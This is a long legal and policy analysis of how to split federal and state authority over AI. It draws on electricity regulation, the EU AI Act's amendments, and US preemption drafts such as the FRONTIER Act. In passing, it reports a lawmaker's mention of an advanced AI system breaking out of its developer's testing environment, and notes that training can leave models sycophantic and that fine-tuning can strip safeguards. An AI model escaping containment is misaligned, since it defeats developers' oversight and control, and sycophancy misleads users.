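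Bundling also affects who regulates delivery. When FERC required utilities to open their lines to competitors, it covered wholesale customers and retail customers who bought delivery separately from power, but not bundled retail service. New York argued that FERC had gone too far, and Enron, then a large power trader, argued that it had not gone far enough. In the 2002 case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both challenges. It held that FERC could decline to regulate the delivery part of a bundled retail sale, in part because regulating it would raise hard questions about state authority over retail sales. Three Justices dissented on this point, finding FERC's reasons inadequate. The Court did not decide whether FERC had the power to regulate that delivery.

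As a result, two households can receive power over the same high-voltage line while different governments oversee the terms of delivery, depending on whether their suppliers sell delivery separately. FERC has authority over retail delivery only if the utility chooses to sell it separately or the state requires it to. Large AI developers that both sell access to their models and run their own chatbots resemble the utilities of 1935, so federal authority limited in the same way would not cover much of what they do.

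### Development and use

Federal proposals have mostly favored the development line, under which the federal government regulates the development of models and states regulate their use. The fullest official version is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March. It calls on Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep control of zoning for data centers and of how their own agencies, police and schools use AI. They could also keep enforcing general laws against developers and users, including laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

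The framework also limits state regulation beyond development. A state could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for an activity that is lawful without AI, and it could not punish a developer for a third party's unlawful conduct with its model. Screening job applicants is lawful without AI, so an employer could argue that a state rule specific to AI hiring tools is an undue burden. In practice, the framework separates general laws from AI-specific laws as much as it separates development from use. It also opposes creating any new federal rulemaking body for AI, so Congress would take authority over development away from the states without creating a federal regulator like FERC to oversee it.

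The idea predates the framework. *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* (Ball and Rozenshtein, 2024) responded to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million to train swear that the models could not cause mass casualties with weapons or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. Ball and Rozenshtein sorted AI rules into three levels. Model-level rules include licensing and mandatory safety standards. Use-level rules govern AI in particular settings, such as classrooms or insurance companies. Conduct-level rules are ordinary laws that apply whatever technology a person uses. They wanted Congress to displace state rules at the model level.

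They suggested three ways to do this. Congress could protect the distribution of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It could reserve technical standards for federal agencies. Or it could stop states from imposing liability that goes beyond a presumption that users are responsible for what they do with a model. The White House's later clause on third parties is similar to this last idea.

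The main argument for the development line is that one state's rule about training affects the whole country. Ball and Rozenshtein added that a single state's view of acceptable risk, particularly California's, may not match the nation's. They compared models to electrical outlets, which do not differ from state to state. But American outlets are uniform without federal preemption, mainly because manufacturers follow an industry standard and states and cities adopt a privately written electrical code, often with their own changes. Their other example, mobile phones, works better because the federal government controls the radio spectrum.

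The line between use and development is hard to apply when a state regulates use in a way that affects design. Suppose Ohio forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm. A company could comply by adding a filter, but retraining the model might work better. A court would have to decide whether Ohio had regulated use or development. If the court goes by the wording of the law, a state can regulate training indirectly by demanding results that only training can deliver. If it goes by the law's practical effect, the states lose many of their consumer protections. Either way, judges would be doing the sort of case-by-case analysis that the Colton decision was meant to avoid.

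Ball and Rozenshtein acknowledged that clear lines between the levels cannot always be drawn and that even a targeted law would probably restrict some rules on use. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act also drew its line at development. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of advanced models, but argued that its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good as written. The Future of Privacy Forum considered the preemption clause far narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Both descriptions could turn out to be right, because the clause's effect depends on how broadly courts read "development".

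### Models and systems in the European Union

A legislature can also divide authority by object, giving one regulator the AI model and another the products built with it. This would often produce the same result as the development line, but the two can differ, for example when a developer publishes a model's parameters. Publishing is distribution, so a federal law that covers only development would probably leave it to the states, while one that covers models would leave it to the federal government.

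The European Union has the most developed version of this division. Its AI Act of 2024 applies in every member state. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act covers "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models" separately. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has exclusive authority over general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most systems. If a French company built the homework tutor on an American developer's model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a French authority would supervise the tutor.

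An advantage of this division is that the central regulator would supervise a model even if its developer never sold access to it separately. An integrated company therefore could not avoid that regulator the way an integrated utility avoided federal price regulation. But the company's own chatbot would have two supervisors, one for the model and one for the app around it. If the chatbot gave dangerous advice, each could blame the part that the other supervises.

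Legislators dealt with this by giving both parts to the AI Office. In the amended text from the Council of the EU (2026), the office has exclusive authority over an AI system when one provider, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the system and its underlying model. It also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. The amendment entered into force on July 27 (CADE, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*), and the office's exclusive authority began to apply on August 2 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*).

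The same-provider rule does not cover AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, or AI used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. It also excludes certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists most of these as matters that the AI Office no longer handles. Companies and public bodies that only use a provider's chatbot also remain under national supervision. If a school in Ljubljana adopts a developer's own chatbot, the AI Office supervises the developer and a Slovenian authority supervises the school.

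The amended Act also contains procedures for cases that involve both levels. A national authority with good reason to suspect a violation by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the office to act. The office must then announce within four months that it will act or explain why it won't. Providers of high-risk systems the office supervises report serious incidents to it, and it passes the information to the national authority where the provider is based. Before the office takes a system off a national market, it must notify the authority there.

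The EU therefore puts an AI developer that does everything itself mostly under the central regulator, whereas American electricity law leaves integrated utilities mostly to the states. The European choice seems better suited to AI, because the office that examines the model can best tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the app.

Two chatbots that behave identically can have different supervisors if one runs on its maker's own model and the other on a licensed model. A merger could move a chatbot from a national authority to the AI Office. This is tolerable in Europe because both levels enforce the same Act. Under the American proposals, federal and state governments would write different rules, so a change of ownership could change a chatbot's legal duties as well as its supervisor.

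The European record is still short, because the AI Office has had its exclusive role for four months and most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Legislators postponed those duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

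Fine-tuning is another difficulty, because it may produce a new model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a rough test: a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. But removing a model's safeguards can take much less training than that.

### Sale for resale

If Congress applied the Federal Power Act's definition directly to AI, the federal government would regulate a developer's sale of model access to a business for use in a product it sells, while the states would regulate the developer's sale of its own chatbot to the public. Neither the White House nor the sponsors of the House bills proposed this.

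The idea has some appeal because developers already meter and bill their customers' use, and they usually have separate contracts for businesses and consumers. But deciding which customers are resellers would be harder than it was in Colton. Colton plainly resold electricity. An aluminum smelter uses a great deal of electricity and includes the cost in the price of its metal, but it doesn't resell electricity. The firm behind the homework tutor is somewhere in between, because it relays questions and answers as a reseller would but also adds parts of its own as a manufacturer would. Courts would have to decide how much a firm must add before it stops being a reseller.

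Some of the most important activities involve no sale, such as publishing a model's parameters for free or using a new model only inside the company that developed it. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Erin Houchin mentioned an advanced system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. An incident like that can happen before the developer has any customers.

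Congress also chose wholesale sales in 1935 to close the gap left by the Attleboro ruling. No court has created a similar gap for sales of model access, so drawing the line there would copy the electricity division even though the problem it solved is absent.

### The size of the developer

A numerical threshold is as close to a bright line as AI regulation is likely to get. The June draft defined frontier models, the most advanced ones, as those trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. It covered developers of these models with gross revenue above $50 million. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, assigns duties in tiers based on the developer's size. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said that tying coverage to research spending would limit the bill to a "handful" of companies and spare startups.

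Electricity law uses a size threshold too. Since 2005 the Federal Power Act has exempted cooperatives that sell less than 4 million megawatt-hours a year from most of its rate provisions. But this threshold only creates an exemption from federal rules. If size instead divided federal from state authority over AI, the largest developers would follow one national rulebook, while small companies would face the laws of up to fifty states. This would undercut the argument that preemption protects startups.

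The FRONTIER Act avoids this by using size to determine which companies have federal duties, and a separate provision to determine which state laws the Act displaces. Drafters who separate these questions need to check that mid-sized developers are still covered. If federal duties apply only to the largest developers but states lose their authority over all developers, a mid-sized developer may have no duties under either federal or state law.

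The thresholds also go out of date. As training becomes more efficient, a developer can match the capability of last year's largest model with less computing power, and so fall below the threshold. Revenue and spending are easier to audit, but a small company can still train a dangerous model. The June draft addressed part of the problem by requiring yearly recommendations on its definitions, starting by 2028.

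### The type of risk

Congress could instead make the federal government responsible for catastrophic risks, such as AI helping people make biological weapons, and leave everyday harms to consumers with the states. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach. It would preempt state law on the functions that the bill would perform on catastrophic risk, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill tracker BillTrack50 describes those functions as transparency about risks, auditing and incident reporting, and notes that states would keep authority over consumer protection and the protection of minors.

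The argument for this line is that it matches the best reason for a federal role, expertise. It also doesn't depend on how a company organizes its business. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so federal authority would extend from training into use.

David Beier, a former adviser to Vice President Al Gore, makes a broader proposal in The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*. He would give the federal government the leading role in national security, cybersecurity, weapons and transnational crime. The states would keep authority over data centers' effects on electricity, water and local economies, and over traditional lawsuits for claims such as negligence and fraud. He regards state safety laws for advanced models as a good start that a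 similar federal law could later replace.

The categories in his lists can overlap. He assigns the crime of bank fraud to the federal government and lawsuits for fraud to the states, so if criminals use a chatbot to empty a retiree's bank account, the case is on both lists. Cyberattacks are even harder to place, because the same ability can disable one dentist's computers or a region's hospitals, and nobody knows in advance which.

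A drafter can set a threshold for deaths or damage, but its reach also depends on whether the harm must come from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that California, New York and Illinois include this requirement in their definitions of catastrophic risk, while the June draft did not. Without it, many small attacks could together count as a catastrophe and move from state to federal oversight. The federal government would then have more authority than the word "catastrophic" suggests.

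This line would also disappoint much of the industry. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the trade group was still arguing for a single rulebook in late November. Dividing authority by risk would give companies one set of rules for catastrophic dangers, but states could still pass different consumer laws. A developer could also face conflicting demands about the same model if, for example, a federal rule required it to keep records of suspicious conversations and a state privacy law required it to delete them.

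### One chatbot under all five lines

Suppose a large developer offers its own chatbot to the public and also sells access to the same model to the small firm behind the homework tutor. Both products give a teenager dangerous dieting advice. The table shows which government would have authority under each line if Congress applied it strictly.

| What the line runs along | The developer's own chatbot | The homework tutor | Who could act on the dieting advice |
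|---|---|---|---|
| Development and use | Federal for training; state for how the company offers the chatbot | Federal for training the original model; state for the tutor; fine-tuning is open to dispute | The state, unless its remedy amounts to a rule about training |
| Model and system | Federal for the model; state for the app (the EU gives both to the central regulator) | Federal for the model; state for the tutor | The state for filters and instructions; federal for faults in the model |
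| Sale for resale | State | Federal for the sale of model access; state for the tutor's sale to schools | The state for the chatbot; possibly both for the tutor |
| Size of the developer | Federal | State for the small firm; federal for the model's developer | Federal for the chatbot; mainly the state for the tutor |
| Type of risk | Federal for catastrophic risks; state for consumer harms | Federal for catastrophic risks; state for consumer harms | The state, for both products |

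Only the division by risk gives the same answer for both products. A parent in Ohio would complain to the same state office whether the advice came from the chatbot or the tutor. Under a division by size, the parent would need to know whether the company was large enough to come under federal law.

If the teenager instead asks for instructions to make a nerve agent, dividing by risk puts both products under federal oversight, which is probably where such a case belongs. Dividing at development would still leave the state in charge of how the companies offer their products, even though the state would be far less able to judge whether the instructions worked.

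### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

Wholesale regulation works partly because a kilowatt-hour is the same product whoever generated it. Colton's residents didn't need to know which dam or power station supplied their electricity, and California's commission didn't need to inspect the dam to regulate their bills. Mostly, a cost passes from federal to state regulation, and the state commission includes it in the retail rate.

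Products inherit behavior from the model they are built on. If training leaves a model too ready to agree with its users, every product built on it may have the same fault to some degree. The tutor's makers can add instructions to counter the fault, but they may not know it exists, and they usually can't remove it. A state that regulated only the tutor would be dealing with the results of decisions the developer made earlier, under federal supervision.

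The influence also runs the other way. A federal agency might test a model and find it safe, and another firm might then change its behavior by fine-tuning it. With open-weight models, as Ball and Rozenshtein noted, some people worry that anyone could remove the safety features. A utility can't change the electricity it buys in a way that invalidates FERC's earlier decision about the price. If one regulator oversees models and another oversees their uses, they therefore need a way to share what they learn, which matters much less for electricity.

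Electricity does have one hazard that spreads in a similar way. A failure on one company's lines can cause blackouts across several states, as happened in August 2003, when about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Congress addressed this danger separately from the division between wholesale and retail sales. In 2005 it gave FERC power to approve and enforce reliability standards for everyone who owns, operates or uses the high-voltage grid. This power covers even city-owned utilities and cooperatives that are otherwise exempt from most federal regulation, though the U.S. Code specifies that complying with the standards does not bring these utilities under FERC's authority for other purposes. States kept their authority over retail prices and local service.

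This is a closer precedent for regulating catastrophic AI risk than the wholesale line is. It suggests that Congress could give a federal agency authority over a few dangers wherever they arise and leave the states most of their authority over everything else. But the reliability standards depend on things engineers can measure, such as the grid's frequency or the distance between a power line and the nearest tree. Regulators have no comparably dependable way to measure whether a model could cause a catastrophe, so the federal agency would often be arguing about whether a danger was within its authority.

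## Wording the clause that displaces state law

The Federal Power Act has no clause listing the state laws it displaces, so judges have had to work out its effect on the states. The AI bills of 2025 and 2026 rely on express preemption, so a judge would start from the wording of one clause. Small differences in that wording could decide whether a state keeps its chatbot laws, even if everyone agrees that the federal government should regulate development and the states should regulate use.

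### From "relating to" to "expressly regulates"

The broadest common wording displaces state laws "relating to" a subject, and the 1978 airline statute uses a version of it. State attorneys general tried to stop misleading fare advertisements under their ordinary consumer protection laws, arguing that Congress had meant to displace only laws written for airlines. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court disagreed and held that the statute displaced any state enforcement with a "connection with" or "reference to" fares, routes or services.

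Broad wording also leaves the boundary unclear. A 1974 statute displaces state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans, and two decades of lawsuits followed. In 1995 the Supreme Court acknowledged that the phrase has no natural limit, since almost anything relates to almost anything else. It upheld a New York surcharge on hospital bills even though the surcharge made some benefit plans more expensive. A clause covering state laws "relating to" AI development would probably lead to similar lawsuits.

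The White House framework and the failed Senate compromise of 2025 both contain the phrase "undue burden." To decide whether either one displaces a state law, a judge would have to weigh that law's burden, much as judges do under the dormant Commerce Clause.

That approach has the advantage of letting light rules survive even when they mention AI. But a legislature cannot know in advance whether its law is valid, and the answer may vary by company. A $2 million filter is a trivial expense for the largest developers but could bankrupt a startup. "Undue burden" was also the constitutional test for abortion restrictions from 1992 until 2022, when the Court abandoned it, partly because judges had found it hard to apply.

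The June 2026 House draft uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, could find no existing preemption statute that uses it, so no line of cases shows what it means. He places it between "relating to" and "expressly regulates", the phrase in the 2003 federal law on spam email. Under the spam law, a judge mostly has to check whether the state statute regulates commercial email by name. Of the four wordings, "expressly regulates" is the closest to the wholesale line in its simplicity, but it is also the easiest to evade, because a state can write a law about "software products" that affects only AI in practice.

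Suppose Ohio has three rules: one that makes developers filter self-harm material from their training data, one that bans chatbots that encourage self-harm, and its ordinary negligence law. The table shows how each rule would probably fare if Congress paired each wording with "the development of AI models".

| Wording | Training-data rule | Chatbot ban | Negligence suit against a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
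| "relating to" | Falls | Probably falls if companies would comply partly by retraining | May fall unless Congress exempts general laws |
| "unduly burdening" | Depends on cost and benefit, but is at most risk because it changes the model in every state | Probably stands | Probably stands |
| "specifically regulating" | Falls | Disputed | Stands |
| "expressly regulating" | Falls | Stands | Stands |

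### What a law aims at and what it does

Judges can classify a law like the chatbot ban by its aim or by what it makes companies do. The Supreme Court has used both approaches in energy cases.

*ONEOK v. Learjet* (2015) concerned natural gas, where federal law separates wholesale from retail sales much as it does for electricity. Factories, hospitals and other large users bought gas directly from pipeline companies and their affiliates. They sued under state antitrust laws, alleging that the companies had given false price reports to the trade publications whose indexes determined what buyers paid. The reports also moved wholesale prices, and FERC has power over practices that affect those prices. The companies argued that federal law therefore displaced the state antitrust claims.

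The Court ruled for the buyers by 7 to 2, stressing the importance of "the target at which the state law aims". It contrasted antitrust law, which is aimed at every business in the state, with a Kansas order it had struck down in 1963. That order had dictated how interstate pipelines divided their purchases among gas wells. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that the Court should have asked only whether the state was regulating conduct within FERC's authority, whatever the law's aim. The majority did not decide whether the antitrust suits might conflict with particular federal rules.

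A year later, in *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), Maryland lost even though its aim was legitimate. The state feared a power shortage. Plants in the region sell "capacity", a promise to be available to generate, in an auction that the regional grid operator runs under FERC-approved rules. Maryland thought the auction price was too low and uncertain to attract a new plant, and FERC had refused to lengthen the short price guarantee for new plants. So the state chose a company to build a gas-fired plant and ordered local utilities to sign a twenty-year contract with it.

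In an example with invented round numbers, the plant sells 600 megawatts of capacity, and the contract guarantees it $200 per megawatt per day.

- If the auction price is $140, the plant earns 600 × $140 = $84,000 a day from the auction. The utilities add the missing $60 per megawatt, or $36,000. The plant ends up with $120,000, which is $200 per megawatt.
- If the auction price is $230, the plant earns $138,000 and pays the utilities back 600 × $30 = $18,000. It again ends up with $120,000.
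- If the plant fails to sell its capacity in the auction, the utilities pay nothing.

The plant's income per megawatt was therefore fixed as long as its capacity sold in the auction. This gave its owner a strong incentive to offer that capacity at the lowest price the rules allowed, which could lower the price its competitors received. Competing generators brought the lawsuit.

The Court ruled against Maryland without dissent. FERC had decided that the auction would set the price for these sales. Maryland had in effect replaced the federal price with its own by paying $60 on top of $140, and only for capacity sold in that auction. The justices accepted that encouraging new power plants was a legitimate goal, but held that the state could not pursue it by setting a wholesale rate.

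Suppose Maryland had instead paid the plant $36,000 a day for being built and ready to run, whether or not it sold anything in the auction. On a day when the auction price was $140, the plant would have had the same total income. But the state's payment would not have been part of the price of a wholesale sale. The Court said its ruling did not prevent states from supporting new plants through measures "untethered to a generator's wholesale market participation". It declined to say whether tax breaks, direct subsidies or state-owned plants were lawful.

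New York and Illinois responded by paying nuclear plants for producing power without carbon emissions. In 2018 two federal appeals courts upheld the programs because the plants received the payments whether or not they sold in the auction. The programs still affected auction prices by keeping open plants that might otherwise have closed, but the courts treated this as a side effect of regulating power plants, which states may do. The Supreme Court had taken a similar view of side effects when it upheld a federal rule in *FERC v. EPSA* (2016).

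*National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) is the strongest case for looking at a law's effect, though it is not about energy. After a video showed workers at a California slaughterhouse abusing sick cows, the state barred slaughterhouses from butchering animals that could not walk and required them to kill such animals humanely at once. It also banned the sale of the meat. Federal rules let an inspector examine a pig that is lying down and sometimes approve it for slaughter later. The federal meat inspection statute forbids states to impose requirements on a slaughterhouse's operations "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones.

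California defended the sales ban as a rule about what happens after the animal leaves the slaughterhouse. The Court unanimously rejected this, because the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in a way it disapproved of. The Court distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for human food, which keep a kind of animal out of the slaughterhouse altogether and don't regulate how workers handle the animals that arrive.

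### Section 121 of the Great American AI Act

The preemption clause in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is in Section 121. For three years, no state or local government could establish, continue in effect or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The words "continue in effect" make clear that the clause covers existing laws as well as future ones.

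The clause's reach depends largely on its definitions. A model is "the set of parameter values or weights" that results from training, so the app around it is not part of the model. Development covers what a developer does before deployment: choosing the goals of training, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for release. Deploying a model means making it available "for use, copying, or combination with other software".

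The draft's definition of a developer includes smaller companies because it counts anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. If the firm behind the homework tutor fine-tunes the model it licenses, an Ohio law about that fine-tuning is a law about development, but Ohio could still regulate the finished tutor.

The draft is less clear about internal use because it defines deployment twice. For the federal safety duties, a developer deploys a frontier model only by making it available to a third party. The separate definition in Section 121 does not mention third parties. Under it, a developer that lets its own engineers use a new model has arguably made the model available for use, and so has deployed it. On that reading, a state could regulate how the company uses the model internally before any customer has access to it. The draft does not show whether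 the sponsors intended this.

Section 121 also lists what it leaves alone:

- laws "of general applicability", and remedies under the common law, such as negligence suits;
- laws on activities that occur upon or after a model's deployment, including laws on any product or service that incorporates a model;
- the powers that the Act itself gives to states, such as the power of a state attorney general to sue over certain violations.

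These exemptions apply only to Section 121, and Section 112 also displaces some state law. It would bar people harmed by a catastrophe from suing the licensed auditor that had assessed the model, under state or federal law, unless they could prove in federal court, by clear and convincing evidence, that willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The draft would therefore block some common-law suits even though Section 121 exempts them from preemption.

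In return for taking authority over development from the states, the draft would impose several federal duties. Frontier developers would have to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the government. Those with more than $500 million in gross revenue would also have to undergo audits by organizations licensed by the Commerce Department's AI center. Breaking the audit rules could bring fines of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation. Bullock adds that the center would get $100 million a year and the power to write detailed regulations, which state agencies would struggle to match. He also found weaknesses in the draft, since a company might face no penalty for ignoring an auditor's advice and the whistleblower protections cover only employees who report violations of federal law.

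The exchange is uneven because the federal duties apply only to developers of frontier models, while Section 121 displaces state laws on the development of "any" model. Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk with federal versions. He doesn't think a court would read Section 121 that narrowly.

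### The dispute over the word "model"

Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does. He concedes that "specifically regulating" is narrower than "relating to". But courts have applied functional tests to the preemption clauses in statutes on meat inspection, trucking, air pollution and energy efficiency, which are worded more broadly than Section 121, to keep states from escaping preemption through clever drafting. In 2023, for example, a federal appeals court struck down a Berkeley, California, ban on gas pipes in new buildings. Federal law displaces local rules on the energy use of appliances such as stoves, and the court held that the pipe ban was such a rule.

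Bullock concludes from these cases that Section 121 would probably displace a state law if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it develops a model, even if the law's text concerned deployment. That could include some state laws on children's use of chatbots, since the surest way to change a chatbot's behavior may be to train it differently. He is more worried about future laws, because he expects states to pass stronger safety laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as models become more capable, and Section 121 would displace those that regulated development.

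*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, accuses Bullock of repeatedly writing "AI development" where the draft has "AI model development". Only a few companies train frontier models. Dozens of significant models come out each year, compared with hundreds of thousands of AI systems, and building a system usually doesn't change a model's parameters. The reply also points out that state laws use "developer" for anyone who builds an AI product. A company that a state calls a developer may therefore be a deployer under Section 121, in which case the state's rules for it would survive.

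The author accepts that courts won't let states use wordplay to get around preemption. But regulating products is what the draft encourages states to do. A chatbot company can meet most child-safety rules without retraining its model, by using filters, standing instructions, age settings, parental controls or human review. Many such companies couldn't retrain a model anyway, because they only buy access to one. The author also doubts that a law would "specifically" regulate model development just because a company had to retrain a model to comply.

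The two writers therefore disagree about whether Section 121 would displace particular laws in Texas, Colorado and Idaho. The reply is more convincing on the text, because the definition of a model excludes the app and the exemption for laws on products that incorporate a model is broad. Bullock called that exemption "somewhat opaque", but it seems fairly clear for a law whose duties apply to the finished product.

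The reply is weaker on two other points. Its claim that few state laws regulate model development describes the laws of 2026, so it doesn't answer Bullock's concern about later ones. A strong state law on training in 2028 would fall under Section 121 however carefully a judge read the word "model". The exemption for post-deployment laws also doesn't settle whether Section 121 would displace a product rule that developers could meet only by retraining the model, which is the kind of rule at issue in the slaughterhouse case.

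### What the energy cases add to the dispute

*ONEOK* and *Hughes* are about implied preemption, whereas a judge applying Section 121 would begin with its text. The two cases don't help interpret "specifically" or "model," but they are useful for deciding how to treat a state law that regulates one thing and affects another.

The cases mostly support the newsletter on that issue. In *ONEOK* the Court let a state law stand although it applied to conduct that affected wholesale prices, and after *Hughes* courts upheld the nuclear payments although they affected the auction. If judges followed the same approach, Ohio's ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm would not be preempted merely because some developers chose to comply by retraining. The draft's findings also support this reading, because they describe its purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development,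 which is close to the question the Court asked in *ONEOK*.

*Hughes* also supports part of Bullock's argument, because Maryland lost despite its good motives. A state could not save a rule about training data by showing that it wanted to protect children. It would also have trouble defending a rule that let companies sell a chatbot only if the underlying model had gone through a particular kind of training. That condition would tie the sale of a product to a development decision, much as Maryland tied its payment to the auction.

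The comparison is less helpful for a rule that doesn't mention training. In *Hughes*, anyone reading the contract could see that the payment depended on a sale in the auction. With a safety rule, the two sides' engineers would disagree about whether a chatbot company can comply without retraining, and the answer may change as filters improve. If many small companies were already complying without changing a model's parameters, that would be good evidence for the state.

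How a state words the duty it imposes on companies also affects whether its law survives under Section 121. If Ohio required companies to take reasonable steps to detect and interrupt conversations about self-harm, a filter would probably be enough. If it made companies liable whenever a chatbot encouraged self-harm, a developer could argue that filters miss too much and that the law in effect requires better model training. States would be safer requiring measures that companies can add to the product.

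The Maryland case also depended on the state having overridden a federal decision, the auction price. Section 121 would displace state rules on developing smaller models without any comparable federal decision about those models. Judges could not ask whether a state had interfered with a federal choice, so they would have to rely on the clause's wording alone.

Congress could settle most of this with one more sentence. It could adopt the newsletter's reading by providing that a state law regulates development only if its terms require or forbid an act listed in the definition of development. It could adopt Bullock's by also counting any law that a developer cannot meet without changing how it trains a model. The sponsors would have to agree on which reading they meant, and legislators sometimes leave such disagreements unresolved because vague wording lets both sides vote for the bill.

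### The trouble with "generally applicable"

Almost every proposal to displace state AI laws exempts laws that are "generally applicable". An antitrust statute like the ones in *ONEOK* clearly qualifies, while California's transparency law for frontier AI companies clearly does not. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found little agreement about the cases in between and no court decision that resolves them.

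His best example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, the law on imitations of musicians that Senator Blackburn wanted to protect. It bans unauthorized copies of an artist's voice by any technological means and does not single out AI, but legislators passed it because AI had made such copies easy. A judge would probably call the law general based on its text, but might not based on its purpose. An older law can pose the reverse problem if it was written without AI in mind but burdens AI far more than other technologies, as some privacy laws might.

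The exemption can also affect how the clause it qualifies is read. A general law can hardly be one "specifically regulating" AI models, so an exemption for general laws in Section 121 seems unnecessary. But judges usually try to give every provision some effect, so a developer could argue that "specifically regulating" must cover at least some laws that don't name AI models, or the exemption would be pointless. A drafter who uses narrow wording should therefore say that the exemption is only a clarification. If the clause says "relating to", the exemption is indispensable, as the airline case showed.

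Exempting a state law from preemption also does not guarantee that it survives. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver sued because her 1987 car had no driver's airbag. The federal statute stated that complying with a safety standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. She still lost, 5 to 4, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a verdict requiring airbags would have taken away that choice. The same conflict could arise if the Commerce Department let developers choose among several ways of preventing a model from helping to build weapons, and a jury found a developer negligent for not choosing a particular one. If Congress wants such suits to survive, it should state that the Act does not displace them, either expressly or by implication.

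### How the July bill changed the clause

The June text was a discussion draft meant to gather feedback before a bill was introduced, according to Rep. Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors did not then introduce all of it, and the FRONTIER Act provides legislative text for one part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the act, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). As of September 17, none of the AI bills that had passed committee had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

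The preemption section is almost entirely new. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops "specifically regulating" and the development line. Section 9 would instead bar states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. The new version is very close to the one-to-one exchange that Bullock wanted.

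The change makes the argument about the word "model" much less important. The July bill uses one definition for both AI and AI models, and so no longer limits a model to its parameters, but its list of subjects now limits the clause as the June definition of a model did. The exemption for general laws is also more precise, covering laws "that do not target artificial intelligence developers". That wording favors the *ONEOK* approach and would probably protect most of Tennessee's voice law, because most of it applies to anyone who copies a voice.

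The new clause is also ambiguous. "New" could mean enacted after the Act, and then the California, New York and Illinois laws might survive because they came first. It could also mean additional to the federal duties, and then those laws would be displaced wherever they require more. The summary shows that the sponsors want to displace them, but a judge who relies on the text might not give the summary any weight. The June draft avoided this ambiguity with the words "continue in effect", which the July bill omits.

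The three subjects also leave out some of the strictest rules a state might impose. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, a duty that is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The June draft would probably have displaced that duty, but under Section 9 a state could arguably impose it even though it could not require a yearly report. A developer would answer that another part of the section preserves state rules on AI use only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers regarding training or release. But that condition limits an exemption, and states don't need an exemption for laws the clause never displaced. Sponsors who want to prevent such rules would have to add safety requirements to the list.

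Both texts will expire with this Congress unless they become law by early January, and Trahan's November outline already switches to floor preemption. A floor needs different wording, because a judge would have to decide whether a state law is less protective than the federal one. Sometimes that is easy, as when both laws require the same report and the state allows more time. But suppose the federal law requires reports of major incidents within three days, while Ohio allows ten days but covers many more kinds of incident. Ohio's law is weaker on speed but stronger on coverage. The drafter could have judges compare the laws one duty at a time, or could let the state law stand whenever a company can comply with both, as it easily could here.

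## Testing a line on real state AI laws

Congress drew the wholesale line in 1935, but as the Colton case showed, the courts didn't settle which side some sales fell on until 1964. Someone drafting an AI law can look for such doubtful cases before Congress votes. The drafter applies the proposed line to each law that states have already passed, counts the laws it would displace, and compares the result with what the sponsors meant to displace.

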